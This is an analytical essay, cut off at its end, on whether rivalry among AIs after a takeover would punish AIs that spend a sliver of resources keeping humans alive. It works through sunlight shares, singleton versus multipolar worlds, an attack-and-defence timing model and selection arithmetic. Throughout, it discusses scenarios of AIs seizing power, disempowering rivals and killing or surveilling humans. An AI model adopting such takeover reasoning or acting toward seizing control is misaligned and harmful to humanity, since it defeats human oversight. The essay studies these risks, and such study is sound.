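# Would competition among AIs punish those that spare humanity?

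## The small cost of sparing humanity and the objection from rivalry

Much of the worry about advanced AI is that systems with goals their developers never intended will take effectively all power on Earth, and that humans will have no way of getting it back. Such a takeover would not necessarily cause human extinction. The AIs could kill everyone, make the planet unlivable through their industry without regard for people, or leave humanity a habitable Earth and build elsewhere. Since 2023 a small group of researchers has publicly debated how likely the last outcome is, and much of the debate has been about how many resources it would take. Some of them think leaving humans alive would take a billionth of a very powerful AI's resources or less, in which case even a faint wish to do so might be enough.

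An AI with no competitors can give away a billionth of what it owns without a noticeable loss. But an AI that has to keep up with rivals might fall behind if it gives away that much and they give away nothing.

Almost no one in the debate thinks a completely indifferent AI would spare humanity. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that such an AI would have uses for both the Sun's energy and the energy in living things, and could take both. It would also have a reason to get rid of people, who, having built one superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability), might build another to challenge it. So the argument that sparing humanity would take few resources has to assume that the AI cares about people at least a little, and the question is how little would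 be enough.

### What it would cost to leave humans alive

The simplest item on the bill is sunlight. A civilization that wanted the whole output of the Sun could surround it with solar collectors, an arrangement that goes by the name of a Dyson sphere. Sparing Earth would mean leaving a gap in the collectors. At Earth's distance *d* from the Sun, sunlight spreads evenly over a sphere of area 4π*d*², and Earth blocks a disc of area π*R*², where *R* is its own radius. Its share of the light is therefore

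π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)².

Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, a little under half a billionth, given its radius of 6.4 million metres and its distance of 150 billion metres from the Sun. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives this figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), which disputes the argument that AIs would spare humanity because doing so would take so few resources. He argues that an AI without a motive to spare Earth will refuse to give up even a tiny share of sunlight, much as a man with $170 billion will not send a stranger $77. He also points out that human bodies need far less than a whole lit planet. Eight billion people at 100 watts each use 800 gigawatts, about two parts in a thousand trillion of the Sun's output, so nearly all of the half-billionth goes to the rest of the planet.

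The living things on Earth are worth even less as fuel. Soares recalled, without rechecking the calculation, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. If he is right, an AI that burned everything alive would make a one-time gain of about ten days of Earth's sunlight.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares in a comment under the same post and estimated that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans. He thought sunlight was the wrong thing to look at, because an AI civilization growing as fast as it could would wreck Earth's climate with industrial by-products long before it enclosed the Sun, killing a great many people by accident. Keeping Earth livable would mean growing a little more slowly at the start. He guessed that the delay would be "more like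 a month than a year", and that people who expect AI to improve as abruptly as MIRI does should think in hours or days.

A month's delay loses only a tiny fraction of the resources that can be reached from Earth. The universe is expanding, and every year some galaxies pass permanently out of reach of anything that sets out from here. A probe launched today at close to the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to roughly 16.5 billion light-years away. Measured on today's scale, that boundary moves inward by about one light-year per year. Volume is proportional to the cube of distance, so a year's delay loses about 3 / 16.5 billion of the reachable universe, or two parts in ten billion. A month's delay loses about one and a half parts in a hundred billion, which is well within Christiano's range.

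The calculation only works for a patient AI, one that values a galaxy in the far future about as much as a galaxy now. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, makes this exception in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). His estimates are otherwise close to Christiano's. He thinks sparing humanity would delay the AIs by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and lose them well below a billionth of what they will ultimately have between them. Greenblatt also distinguishes several meanings of "sparing humanity". Keeping Earth's environment intact would take the most resources. Keeping people physically alive in shelters while the oceans boil would take less, and keeping them only as digital copies of their brains might take a trillionth of the total.

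Sparing humanity also carries the risk of leaving a possible enemy alive. Christiano thought that this too was negligible for a very powerful AI, since even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion. He did not extend this argument to weak AIs, for which killing most humans might be the easiest way to win.

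### Why a faint preference could be enough

On these figures, an AI's selfish reason to kill humans is real but tiny, and almost any other consideration outweighs it. Christiano compared it with human spending. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend vastly more than that on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods that they are fairly sure do not exist. An AI with similarly scattered preferences would need only one of them to concern the people who built it. He noted that a faint wish to see humans dead would also outweigh the resource calculation.

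On this view, slight kindness would save humanity. An AI with this trait would be willing to spend a tiny share of its resources, say a billionth, on what weaker beings want. An AI might also spare humans for other reasons, for example because distant civilizations would reward it for keeping them alive. Such reasons affect the comparison in the same way, as a small reason to spare humanity weighed against an even smaller reason not to.

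The meaning of "share" matters a lot. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy of a hundred billion stars. If an AI decides galaxy by galaxy and always likes some other use of a galaxy slightly better than a preserved Earth, it will never preserve Earth, just as a shopper who prefers peaches to apples may only ever buy peaches. Greenblatt answered that he meant an agent that sets aside a fraction of what it has, however much that is. If *k* is the fraction an AI will set aside for weaker beings and *s* is the fraction needed to spare them, it spares them when *k* is at least *s*. The AI in the objection has a *k* of zero, however much it likes a preserved Earth.

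The argument that sparing humanity would take few resources therefore depends on AIs that divide their resources among several goals, and critics doubt that such AIs will exist. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, also suggest that such an AI might use its billionth of the resources on humans it had altered to suit its own preferences. Greenblatt was more hopeful. He put the chance that AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive at perhaps 85 percent, and the chance that small motivations would fail for some other reason at about 20 percent. Together these give a chance of roughly 70 percent that such motivations exist and are sufficient. He has since become somewhat more pessimistic, and in a later comment raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from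 about 25 percent to about 35 percent.

Greenblatt lists a massive industrial race among AIs that cannot coordinate as one reason they might fail to spare humanity. Here we can assume that at least some of the AIs are slightly kind. The problem is what happens in the race to those that act on that kindness.

### Singletons, rivals and who pays

All of the estimates so far compare the resources needed to spare humans with the total resources of AIs. That is the right comparison if there is one AI, or if the AIs act as one. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* pointed out that Soares, by writing "the AI", assumed a single system in charge of the world. The commenter said he would agree with the post on that assumption and disagree without it. Whether a single system would be in charge is also a question for Christiano's more optimistic figures.

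The one-AI case is usually called a singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with one decision-maker at the top, able to fend off any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. An AI that had disabled every other AI would be one. So would a world government that no army could defy, or a coalition of AIs under a treaty that none of them could break, since the definition doesn't limit how many minds take part.

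In a multipolar world, several powerful agents have different goals and none can impose its will on the rest. AI Futures' *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario that starts in such a world, with a leading American company, two domestic competitors one month behind it and a Chinese company more than six months behind. Beren Millidge, in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), contrasts a "polytheistic" world of this kind with a "monotheistic" one dominated by a single AI. In the polytheistic world he imagines, AIs copy themselves until they reach the limit of the available energy, and then undergo strong evolutionary selection.

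Once there are several AIs, the price of leaving humans alone needs a more careful description:

- The sparing cost is what an AI gives up, in resources or time, by leaving humans alive and their habitat livable. The sunlight that passes through a gap in the collectors is an example.
- The collective cost is what sparing humans costs all the AIs taken together. If every AI waits a month for the sake of Earth's climate, the collective cost is the sliver of the universe that slips away in that month.
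- The private cost is what it costs one competitor relative to its rivals. If one AI waits a month and the others use the month to claim the asteroid belt, the universe as a whole loses almost nothing and that AI may lose a great deal.
- Slack is whatever an agent can spend as it likes without endangering its position. A monopolist can keep an unprofitable orchestra going for decades, and a corner shop with a one percent margin cannot.

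Sparing humanity can take a larger share of one AI's resources than of all the AIs' combined, even when none of them is in a hurry. Suppose that a thousand AIs divide the Sun's output equally, and one of them gives up all of Earth's sunlight from its own portion. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, but that AI loses about 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ of its income. This is still small, but the argument that sparing humanity takes few resources started from the first figure, and the thousandfold increase comes only from dividing the ownership. Christiano was aware of this difference, and thought that if humanity died after a takeover, the most likely reason would be a war between AIs, in which a few days could matter.

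### The objection

Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, stated the objection briefly in a 2024 online discussion of whether AIs might be slightly nice. He began with the premise that natural selection is the default. He thinks humans are still subject to evolution, even though they currently pursue many things that do not maximize their number of descendants. Some people want more children than others, in extreme cases hundreds by sperm donation. Unless humanity collectively decides otherwise, the future will contain more and more people like those who want more.

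He expects AIs to be in the same position. There will be a great many of them, competing for resources and building further AIs. Some will care a bit more about humans than others, and some will be more cautious about what they create. The systems that are better at seizing resources, and more inclined to build successors that are too, will become more common. After enough generations, the AI population as a whole will have whatever values were fittest in the early period, and those values will shape everything afterwards. Tyre thought very small amounts of caring were especially likely to wear away in this process. Humanity could survive on so little caring only if the early AIs had it to begin with and if AIs learned to coordinate before many generations of selection had passed.

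He was not certain that superintelligences would coordinate too late. He wrote that he would be moderately surprised if they never learned to coordinate well enough to stop a contest that damaged them all, so he saw the question as mostly one of timing. He also thought it possible that some AIs would be patient enough to put off everything except winning, and that a single AI's lead would compound until no other could catch it. Others in the discussion questioned whether selection would remove a small concern for humans at all.

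The worry extends beyond the fate of humans. Millidge, in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), describes a version in which AIs multiply so quickly that they enter Malthusian competition, where the population grows until there is only just enough for each member. Competition then eliminates any value that does not help an AI reproduce. He goes on to ask whether competition really does this, which is a fair question about Tyre's version too. But Tyre's version is narrower in one respect, because it requires only one weak value to disappear.

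Stated in full, the objection has five premises:

1. There are many AIs, and none of them can impose order on the rest.
2. The AIs differ in how much they would spend on humans, and their successors inherit the difference.
3. Spending on humans lowers an AI's rate of growth or its chance of winning.
4. The competition is long enough, or sharp enough, for this to decide who ends up in control.
5. Neither postponement (competing at full strength now and acting on other values later) nor agreement among the AIs removes the cost.

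If all five premises hold, control passes to AIs that devote no resources to humans, even if some of the early ones would gladly have done so. Humans might still survive because they were useful or because someone else provided for them, but not because of slight kindness. Premise 2 counts an AI that continues to exist as its own successor, so the argument covers a single short war as well as a long series of generations.

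The premises depend on different facts. Premise 1 depends on whether one AI or coalition gets far enough ahead to stop the others, and on how much would change for humans if none did.

Premise 2 depends on how AIs make other AIs, since a successor might be a faithful copy, a redesign or something in between. It also depends on whether selection among successors acts on their ultimate goals or only on how well they compete.

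Assessing premise 3 requires knowing what kind of contest the AIs are in. Growing slightly more slowly is different from arriving a few days late in a race or a war. How much an AI gives up by sparing humans may also depend on whether it only has to leave them alone or has to protect them from other AIs that would not spare them.

Premise 4 is partly arithmetic, since we can calculate how long a handicap of a given size takes to compound into a large difference in resources. The rest depends on whether any contest remains undecided for that long, or is so close that a short delay would decide the outcome.

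Premise 5 raises two questions. One is whether an AI can put off being kind to humans until the competition is over, given that they have to live through it. The other is whether rival AIs can agree to share the burden of sparing humanity and rely on one another to keep the agreement.

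## One dominant AI compared with several rivals

If one AI or one binding coalition wins outright, the objection from rivalry fails at its first premise. The winner is then a singleton, which Bostrom describes as able to stop any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain, including taxation and who gets which territory.

A singleton can spend resources on humans without giving a challenger an opening. To gain on it, a challenger would have to use what the singleton gave up, by growing faster or by seizing something left unguarded. The singleton could stop the challenger or tax away its gains. So a singleton that leaves a billionth of its resources to humans loses only that billionth, and whether it spares them depends only on whether it wants to set aside that much. If it doesn't, or if it has even a faint wish to see humans gone, no other power can protect them.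 Bostrom concedes this danger when he writes that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad."

### How much slack the borderline cases leave

Many possible worlds are hard to classify as having one dominant AI or several rivals. A singleton can contain many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. It could also arise because all advanced minds came to share the same values. An AI that runs as a billion copies is therefore a singleton as long as something at the top can settle disputes among the copies and enforce the result. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that the parts of an AI would never betray the whole because they share its interests. This is plausible for identical copies, but less so for copies that have spent years learning different things. If factions form, and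 one that spends resources on humans can lose its place to one that does not, the same competition occurs within the singleton. The slack to support humans then depends on whether the agency at the top protects the generous faction's budget.

Two AIs of nearly equal strength are not a singleton, since neither can prevent a threat from the other. If each controls half of the Sun's output and one gives up all the sunlight that reaches Earth, it loses about nine parts in ten billion of its energy. Whether that loss matters depends on how much a small disadvantage affects the rivalry. If both can defend themselves reliably, each has almost as much room to spare humanity as a singleton would, once it has set aside resources for its defences. If whoever strikes first wins, even a day's delay to spare humanity may be too long.

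Millidge describes two types of "polytheistic" world, with a sliding scale between them. In an AI oligopoly, a small number of distinct AIs compete in a roughly stable balance, and game theory is the natural way to predict their behavior. In a "fully diluted" world, there are so many AIs that economics and evolutionary theory describe them better.

He expects an oligopoly to resemble a multiplayer strategy game. The leading player could defeat any single rival, so the others ally against it, and after many rounds the alliances tend to harden into two blocs of almost equal strength that fight for the rest of the game. While alliances are still shifting, a member probably has a fair amount of slack, because a bloc gains or loses strength mainly when a whole member changes sides, and a billionth of one member's output is trivial by comparison. But two evenly matched blocs in a permanent war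 would presumably demand everything their members could give.

Sparing Earth is harder for a lone benefactor in the fully diluted world, because the more AIs share the Sun's output, the larger the part of its own income it has to give up. With about 2.2 billion equal AIs, Earth's sunlight would take the entire income of one of them, so many would have to contribute. Millidge thinks such a population might live as an organized society with a market economy, or might fall into a Malthusian trap. In the trap, an AI's income only just covers its upkeep, so it has nothing to give away. In the market society, an AI might have savings to contribute, but something has to enforce the property rights that protect them. If nobody can defy the enforcer, the arrangement is a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

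An AI that rules Earth but expects to meet aliens has a rival that gains from its delays, though the gain may be very small. Bostrom would not call this AI a singleton if the aliens were within reach, and for the same reason he does not count a world government with independent space colonies as one. Suppose that two civilizations expand towards each other at close to the speed of light and each keeps what it reaches first. If one sets out a month late, the border between them shifts by half a light-month. If the border is a billion light-years away, and we ignore the expansion of space, the late starter loses about one part in eight billion of its territory, even if it faces such borders on every side. This assumes that conflict between distant civilizations is defence-dominant, meaning that holding something takes far fewer resources than seizing it. Millidge thinks that it mostly is, once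 the defender has had a long time to settle in. If attackers had the advantage, the late starter might lose much more.

The remaining case is a dominant AI that fears humans will build it a rival. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that taking humans apart would probably be easier than making all of the AI's infrastructure robust against whatever superintelligence they built next, or than monitoring everyone closely enough to catch each attempt while they tried to subvert the surveillance.

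A commenter replied that several superintelligent guards per human would use little energy compared with what humans use. The arithmetic supports this for an AI that controls the Sun. If each of eight billion people had ten guards, and each guard used a kilowatt, ten times the power of a human body, the guards would need 80 trillion watts, about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. But that is more than twenty times the electricity the world generates today. An AI that had only just taken over could not power that many guards, and would have to find a way to watch people that used less energy or else disarm them.

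Soares's argument is therefore strongest soon after a takeover. It also doesn't depend on there being several AIs, and Soares does not expect several to fight for long. Christiano thinks a war between AIs is the most likely reason for humans to die. In his reply, Soares suggested that the two disagree about how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If gaining one is easy, struggles over resources will be short.

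### What would leave one AI in control

In *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model how a contest between AIs might end with one survivor or several. They assume that the first powerful AI would want to disable the others before they could interfere with its plans, and that later AIs would expect this and try to protect themselves. An attack, in their sense, permanently disempowers any target that has not finished its defence, and a finished defence stops every attack. Their simplest model has four parameters, all of them lengths of time:

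- Takeoff time, *T*, runs from the start of an AI's existence until it acts freely on its own goals and is able to plan an attack or a defence.
- Attack time, *A*, is how long it then needs to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time, *D*, is how long it needs to plan and complete a defence.
- Lag time, *L*, is how far the second AI's start falls behind the first's.

The leader can strike at time *T* + *A* at the earliest, and the follower can finish its defence at *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader wins if it gets there first:

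*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, or more simply *A* < *L* + *D*.

Takeoff time doesn't affect which AI wins, as long as it is the same for both. If the follower is 90 days behind and needs 10 days to build a defence, the leader wins if its attack takes less than 100 days. If a defence takes longer than an attack, the leader wins however small its lead is.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider someone who is confident that the lag will be months, that attacks and defences will take days, and that a defence will take about half as long as an attack. The probabilities they choose for this person's beliefs imply at least a 92 percent chance of a single winner. In another of their examples, the lag averages 15 units of time, the attack 30 and the defence 3, and the chance is about 0.3 percent.

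When the AIs can choose what to do, one that would suffer little from a failed attack will usually attack. An AI that does not know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, because an attack is less likely to succeed and a rival may already be preparing one. Extra rivals also give the leader more reason to defend itself, since it must beat each of them in time and divide its resources among the attacks. If it had an independent 90 percent chance of beating each of ten rivals, it would beat all ten only about 35 percent of the time. The chances probably wouldn't be independent, though, because a method that worked against one AI might work against the rest.

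Many developers working at once should also shorten the lags, whereas sudden jumps in ability could lengthen them. The two philosophers assess the balance between attack and defence using cybersecurity research, which suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little and that defenders may gain it when both invest a lot. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, and a defender with a small budget is unlikely to find the same one.

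The model leaves out bargaining, repeated encounters, and any effect of relative strength on who wins. Takeoff time drops out because relative strength has no effect, and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives a reason to doubt that it should drop out. If progress accelerates, an AI might take nine months to go from human level to the point where it mostly improves itself, and only three more to become a strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would then have a strong superintelligence three months before its follower's AI reached the point of mostly improving itself. A defence that would be adequate against an equal might be useless against such a leader.

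Millidge looks at the same process and leans weakly the other way. He argues that to pull far ahead, an AI has to double its abilities in much less time than the length of its lead. If training each successor takes three to six months, the leader in a close race won't have time for many doublings. Wu adds that rivals need only enough strength to resist the leader, which usually takes less time to acquire than the strength to dominate. The United States had the atomic bomb before the Soviet Union but did not gain control of the world. Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. He points to better surveillance and to the historical growth of political units from bands to nation states and international bodies, though he notes that cryptography could make central control harder.

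### Whether humans are safer with one AI or many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans would probably be safer with many superintelligences. Suppose each AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned, meaning its values match humanity's. If one AI wins, humans have a 10 percent chance of a good outcome. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and humans might also gain some influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. But Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein admit that one AI might be safer if lasting wars among many AIs are likely enough, because humans could become a "civilian casualty."

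Their argument relies on a minority of friendly AIs being able to protect humans. According to the objection from rivalry, AIs that are only slightly kind could not do this. Suppose ten AIs survive and each independently has an 85 percent chance of being slightly kind, which is roughly the chance Greenblatt gives for AIs having any such motivation. At least one will almost certainly be kind, but the chance that all ten are is about 20 percent. Ten AIs are therefore much safer than one if a single kind AI is enough to keep humans alive, and much more dangerous if a single unkind AI can ruin Earth.

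Bostrom thinks only a singleton may be able to solve some of the problems that rivals create. It could prevent arms races, stop a race to colonize space from using up the resources everyone wants, and deliberately change which traits evolution favors in a population. Rivals that cannot coordinate can do none of this, even if they would all prefer it.

Having several AIs does not by itself keep humans in charge. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, compares humans under many competing AIs to chimpanzees, which are powerless even though no single human or institution rules the world. But chimpanzees are still alive, so the comparison is much less informative about human survival than about human control.

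### How close today's developers are

In late 2026 the best public models are nearly equal in ability. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, share the top spot on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests of ability. They are three points apart on a competing index from Artificial Analysis (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #195*). In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, just below the top of Epoch's index (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

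Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are months behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long they took to match the closed models' earlier scores and found lags of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon Ergo. Mantell and Stewart put the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity, an obvious means of attack for an AI.

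These figures are evidence that no company is years ahead, which makes a future with several powerful AIs more plausible. But models with similar scores can still have different strengths. An earlier pair, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, were two points apart on the overall index, yet Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model was stronger in mathematics and Anthropic's in software engineering. A high score also doesn't mean that a model can do a professional's job. Hong tested the two current leaders and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

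Companies also have unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that staff at both companies worry about releasing their in-house models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to grow. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that preparing a model for the public takes effort that a company could spend on building the next one, and that getting to superintelligence first is worth far more than today's sales. He adds that as progress accelerates, a lead of the same number of months will represent a larger difference in ability.

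Having a model before its general release can already speed up a company's work. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes a September post in which the head of OpenAI's coding product said that Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release, and that it had moved some plans forward by six months. This is an insider's estimate about product plans, so we can't tell from it how much sooner the next model will arrive.

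Public scores are a rough guide to the lag in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, but almost no guide to attack or defence times. The model also measures the lag between AIs that are free to pursue their own goals, and the first to get free need not come from the company with the best product. If a defence takes a week, a lead of three months will produce a singleton when an attack takes two weeks to prepare, but not when it takes a year.

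## How much a small handicap compounds over time

Suppose several AIs compete without fighting, and each grows by reinvesting what it has. An AI that spends something on humans reinvests a little less and grows a little more slowly, so premise 3 of the objection holds almost by definition. Premise 4, that the contest lasts long enough for this to decide who ends up in control, depends on the numbers. The calculations below are simple models with round inputs, not results from the literature, and they leave out wars and races. They compare an AI that gives something up (the spender) with an otherwise identical rival that starts at the same size and gives up nothing.

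### Giving up a constant fraction

Let *R* be the spender's resources, measured as the power it controls in watts, and let *g* be the rate at which resources grow when an AI reinvests all of them. If the spender always gives up a fraction *c* of what it has, then

d*R*/d*t* = *g*(1 − *c*)*R*.

Here *c* is the spender's handicap, the proportional reduction in its growth rate. Biologists would call it a selection coefficient. By the time the rival has doubled *N* times, the ratio of the spender's size to the rival's is

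2^(−*cN*).

The spender falls to half the rival's size after *N* = 1/*c* doublings. If *c* is Earth's share of the Sun's light, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, that takes about 2.2 billion doublings, or six million years for AIs that double every day.

The universe doesn't have room for that many doublings. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts today, and the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Very roughly, 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, with perhaps 100 billion stars each, which makes 2 × 10²¹ stars. If they were all as bright as the Sun, they would give off 7.6 × 10⁴⁷ watts. That is 3.8 × 10³⁴, or about 2¹¹⁵, times what people use now, so energy use could double only about 115 times before it reached the output of every reachable star. If the number of stars is wrong by a factor of ten, the answer changes by about three doublings.

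| Fraction given up | Example | Doublings until the spender is half the rival's size | Shortfall after 115 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Earth's sunlight, for an AI that owns the whole Sun | 2.2 billion | 0.0000036% |
| 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Earth's sunlight, for one of a thousand equal owners | 2.2 million | 0.0036% |
| 10⁻⁴ | One ten-thousandth of everything | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 10⁻² | One percent of everything | 100 | 55% |

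An AI would have to give away almost one percent of its resources at every stage of its growth to end up half the size of its rival. That percentage is about twenty million times the share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth.

This result assumes that an AI's growth rate doesn't depend on its size. If larger AIs grow faster, a small relative lead keeps widening. Tyre had this possibility in mind when he wrote of a lead that compounds until nobody can catch up. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to size, so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The spender's relative shortfall then roughly doubles each time the rival doubles in size. If the shortfall started at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the spender would be half the rival's size after the rival had doubled 31 times.

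But a rival that took a year over its first doubling would by then be doubling every 15 milliseconds, which no industry could do. If the acceleration lasted for ten doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to less than nine hours and the shortfall would grow about a thousandfold, to 4.6 × 10⁻⁷. So a period of accelerating growth makes small handicaps worse, but it would not make this one large. But if an AI were already 17 percent smaller than its rival when such a period began, it would be less than 40 percent of the rival's size after the rival had doubled three times.

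### Giving up a constant amount

A constant fraction is a strange way to describe sparing Earth, since Earth doesn't get bigger as the AI does. Suppose instead that the spender gives up a fixed amount *C*, and that it starts with resources *R*₀. Then

d*R*/d*t* = *g*(*R* − *C*),

which has the solution

*R*(*t*) = *C* + (*R*₀ − *C*)e^(*gt*).

The rival has *R*₀e^(*gt*). Dividing one by the other, and again counting time in the rival's doublings, gives the spender's relative size as

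1 − (*C*/*R*₀)(1 − 2^(−*N*)).

As *N* grows, the last bracket approaches one, and the spender ends up permanently smaller than its rival by the fraction *C*/*R*₀, the share of its starting resources that it gave up. Half of the loss happens during the first doubling and 99.9 percent during the first ten. The spender ends up about where it would have been if it had never owned *C*, and from then on it grows as fast as anyone.

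The loss therefore depends on how large the AI is when the contest begins. Earth intercepts 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. If each competitor starts with the output of a star like the Sun, an AI that gives up that much permanently loses 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its relative size. If each starts with 10²² watts, the loss is 0.0017 percent, and with 10²⁰ watts it is 0.17 percent. But if each starts with 10¹⁸ watts, about six times Earth's sunlight, the loss is 17 percent.

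When the contest happens therefore matters much more than how long it lasts. Of the 115 doublings between today's energy use and all the reachable stars, the first 13 bring energy use up to the sunlight that reaches Earth (1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts), the next 31 bring it up to the Sun's whole output, and the last 71 extend it to all the reachable stars. Leaving Earth its sunlight is a serious handicap during the first 13 doublings and a few afterwards, but hardly any handicap during the last hundred. Below 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts the formula doesn't apply, because an AI can't give up light that it doesn't yet collect. It gives up room to grow instead, which is worth a great deal while Earth is still the only place with industry.

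An AI that kept people alive without keeping the planet as it is would lose much less early on. Even if feeding everyone took a hundred times the 800 gigawatts that human bodies use, an AI with 10¹⁸ watts would lose only about 0.008 percent of its relative size. An AI under early pressure would therefore have a strong reason to settle for something like keeping people in shelters, as Greenblatt describes.

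An AI willing to give up a billionth of its current resources could leave Earth all of its sunlight only once it controlled 1.7 × 10²⁶ watts, almost half the Sun's output. Before then, it would have to be willing to give up a larger share, or be patient enough to count the gift against everything it will eventually own.

A small delay matters much more to a patient AI if it has rivals. Being 17 percent smaller means being about a quarter of a doubling behind, or eight days for AIs that double every month. An AI with no rivals would lose about four parts in a trillion of the reachable universe from an eight-day delay, and a very slight kindness would be enough to make it accept that loss. If it has one rival, and the two eventually divide the universe in proportion to their sizes, it gets 45 percent instead of 50. In the terms used earlier, the collective cost is four parts in a trillion and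 the private cost is about a tenth of what the AI would otherwise have had.

The AI that spares humanity would still own almost half the universe and could easily keep preserving Earth. If AIs grow steadily without war, one does not disappear just because it is smaller than a rival. Its smaller size would lead to its elimination only under some further condition, such as limited room in which faster-growing AIs crowd out the rest.

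### When selection acts on a small difference

Biologists have a well-developed theory of that situation. In the late 1960s the geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that most genetic changes that spread through a species spread by luck, because they make almost no difference to survival. In the 1970s his colleague Tomoko Ohta extended the idea to slightly harmful changes, which she called nearly neutral. Such a change can spread in a small population because some of its carriers happen to do well, but in a large population the luck averages out and selection removes the change.

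The dividing line is roughly where the population size *N* (now counting competitors, not doublings) multiplied by the handicap *s* equals one. In the simplest model, *N* individuals reproduce by copying themselves, and a new variant without a handicap has a 1/*N* chance of eventually taking over. A small handicap multiplies that chance by about *x*/(e^*x* − 1), where *x* = 2*Ns*. Compared with a variant that has no handicap, the handicapped one is still 90 percent as likely to take over when *Ns* is 0.1, about 31 percent as likely when *Ns* is 1, and about 1/2,200 as likely when *Ns* is 5.

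If sparing Earth reduced each kind AI's growth by a fraction *s* of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, selection would start to matter when *Ns* passed one, at a population *N* of about 2.2 billion. If only one of *N* equal AIs sharing the Sun spared Earth, it would give up *N* × 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income. With that larger *s*, *Ns* is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × *N*², which passes one at about 47,000 AIs. With a thousand AIs, *Ns* is less than 1/2,000, and kindness spreads or dies out almost entirely by luck.

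In a population of *N*, a variant with an advantage *s* needs roughly (2/*s*) ln *N* generations to replace everyone else. With a million equal AIs sharing the Sun, a lone benefactor's handicap is 0.00045, and the AIs that give nothing would take about 61,000 generations to replace those that give. If an AI produces one new generation each time it doubles, only about 115 generations pass before AIs get to the last reachable star. Selection would finish that quickly only if around 800 million equal AIs shared the Sun, in which case the benefactor would have to give up about a third of its income.

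But the limit of 115 applies only to growth. A population that has filled the available space can go on replacing its members for as long as its stars shine. If AIs in a crowded solar system built successors once a year, 61,000 generations would take 61,000 years, a short time compared with the remaining life of the Sun. So premise 4 could hold in a full world where nobody keeps order and one AI bears the whole burden of sparing Earth. It would fail if the kind AIs shared that burden widely enough to bring each one's handicap back towards a billionth.

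The population that matters here is also smaller than a headcount. Geneticists use an "effective" population size, which reflects how much chance affects who reproduces. Most estimates of the long-term effective size for humans are around 10,000, although billions of people are alive. An AI population might consist of billions of copies of a few models. If the copies of each model share its values and succeed or fail together, there might effectively be only a handful of competitors.

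Differences in ability would matter far more than differences in kindness. Suppose that AIs' growth rates vary by about one percent for reasons unrelated to humans, such as better chip designs. That variation is 22 million times the handicap from giving up Earth's sunlight. The fastest-growing AI would take over the population, and if ability is unrelated to kindness, it would be about as likely to be kind as any other AI. The eventual winners' values would then depend on which values the most capable early AIs happened to have.

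Christiano reached a similar view without the formulas. In another exchange with Soares, he wrote that the selection pressure against small amounts of kindness was close to trivial. Whether AIs have any kindness would then depend on the quirks of their minds and training, and could not be settled by arguments about selection. He also thought that preferences made up of many unrelated parts were more likely to include some kindness, since each part is another chance for it to appear. But he accepted that an AI would stop being kind if developers trained it long enough on cases where kindness was a serious liability.

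The arithmetic supports him if a kind AI loses only what it gives to humans, but much less if kindness also affects how the AI competes. An AI that refuses to use a fast but polluting method of making chips, because the pollution would kill people, might lose several percent of its growth while the industry is still on Earth. A handicap of three percent would leave it half its rival's size after the rival had doubled about 33 times.

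### How quickly markets remove costly behaviour

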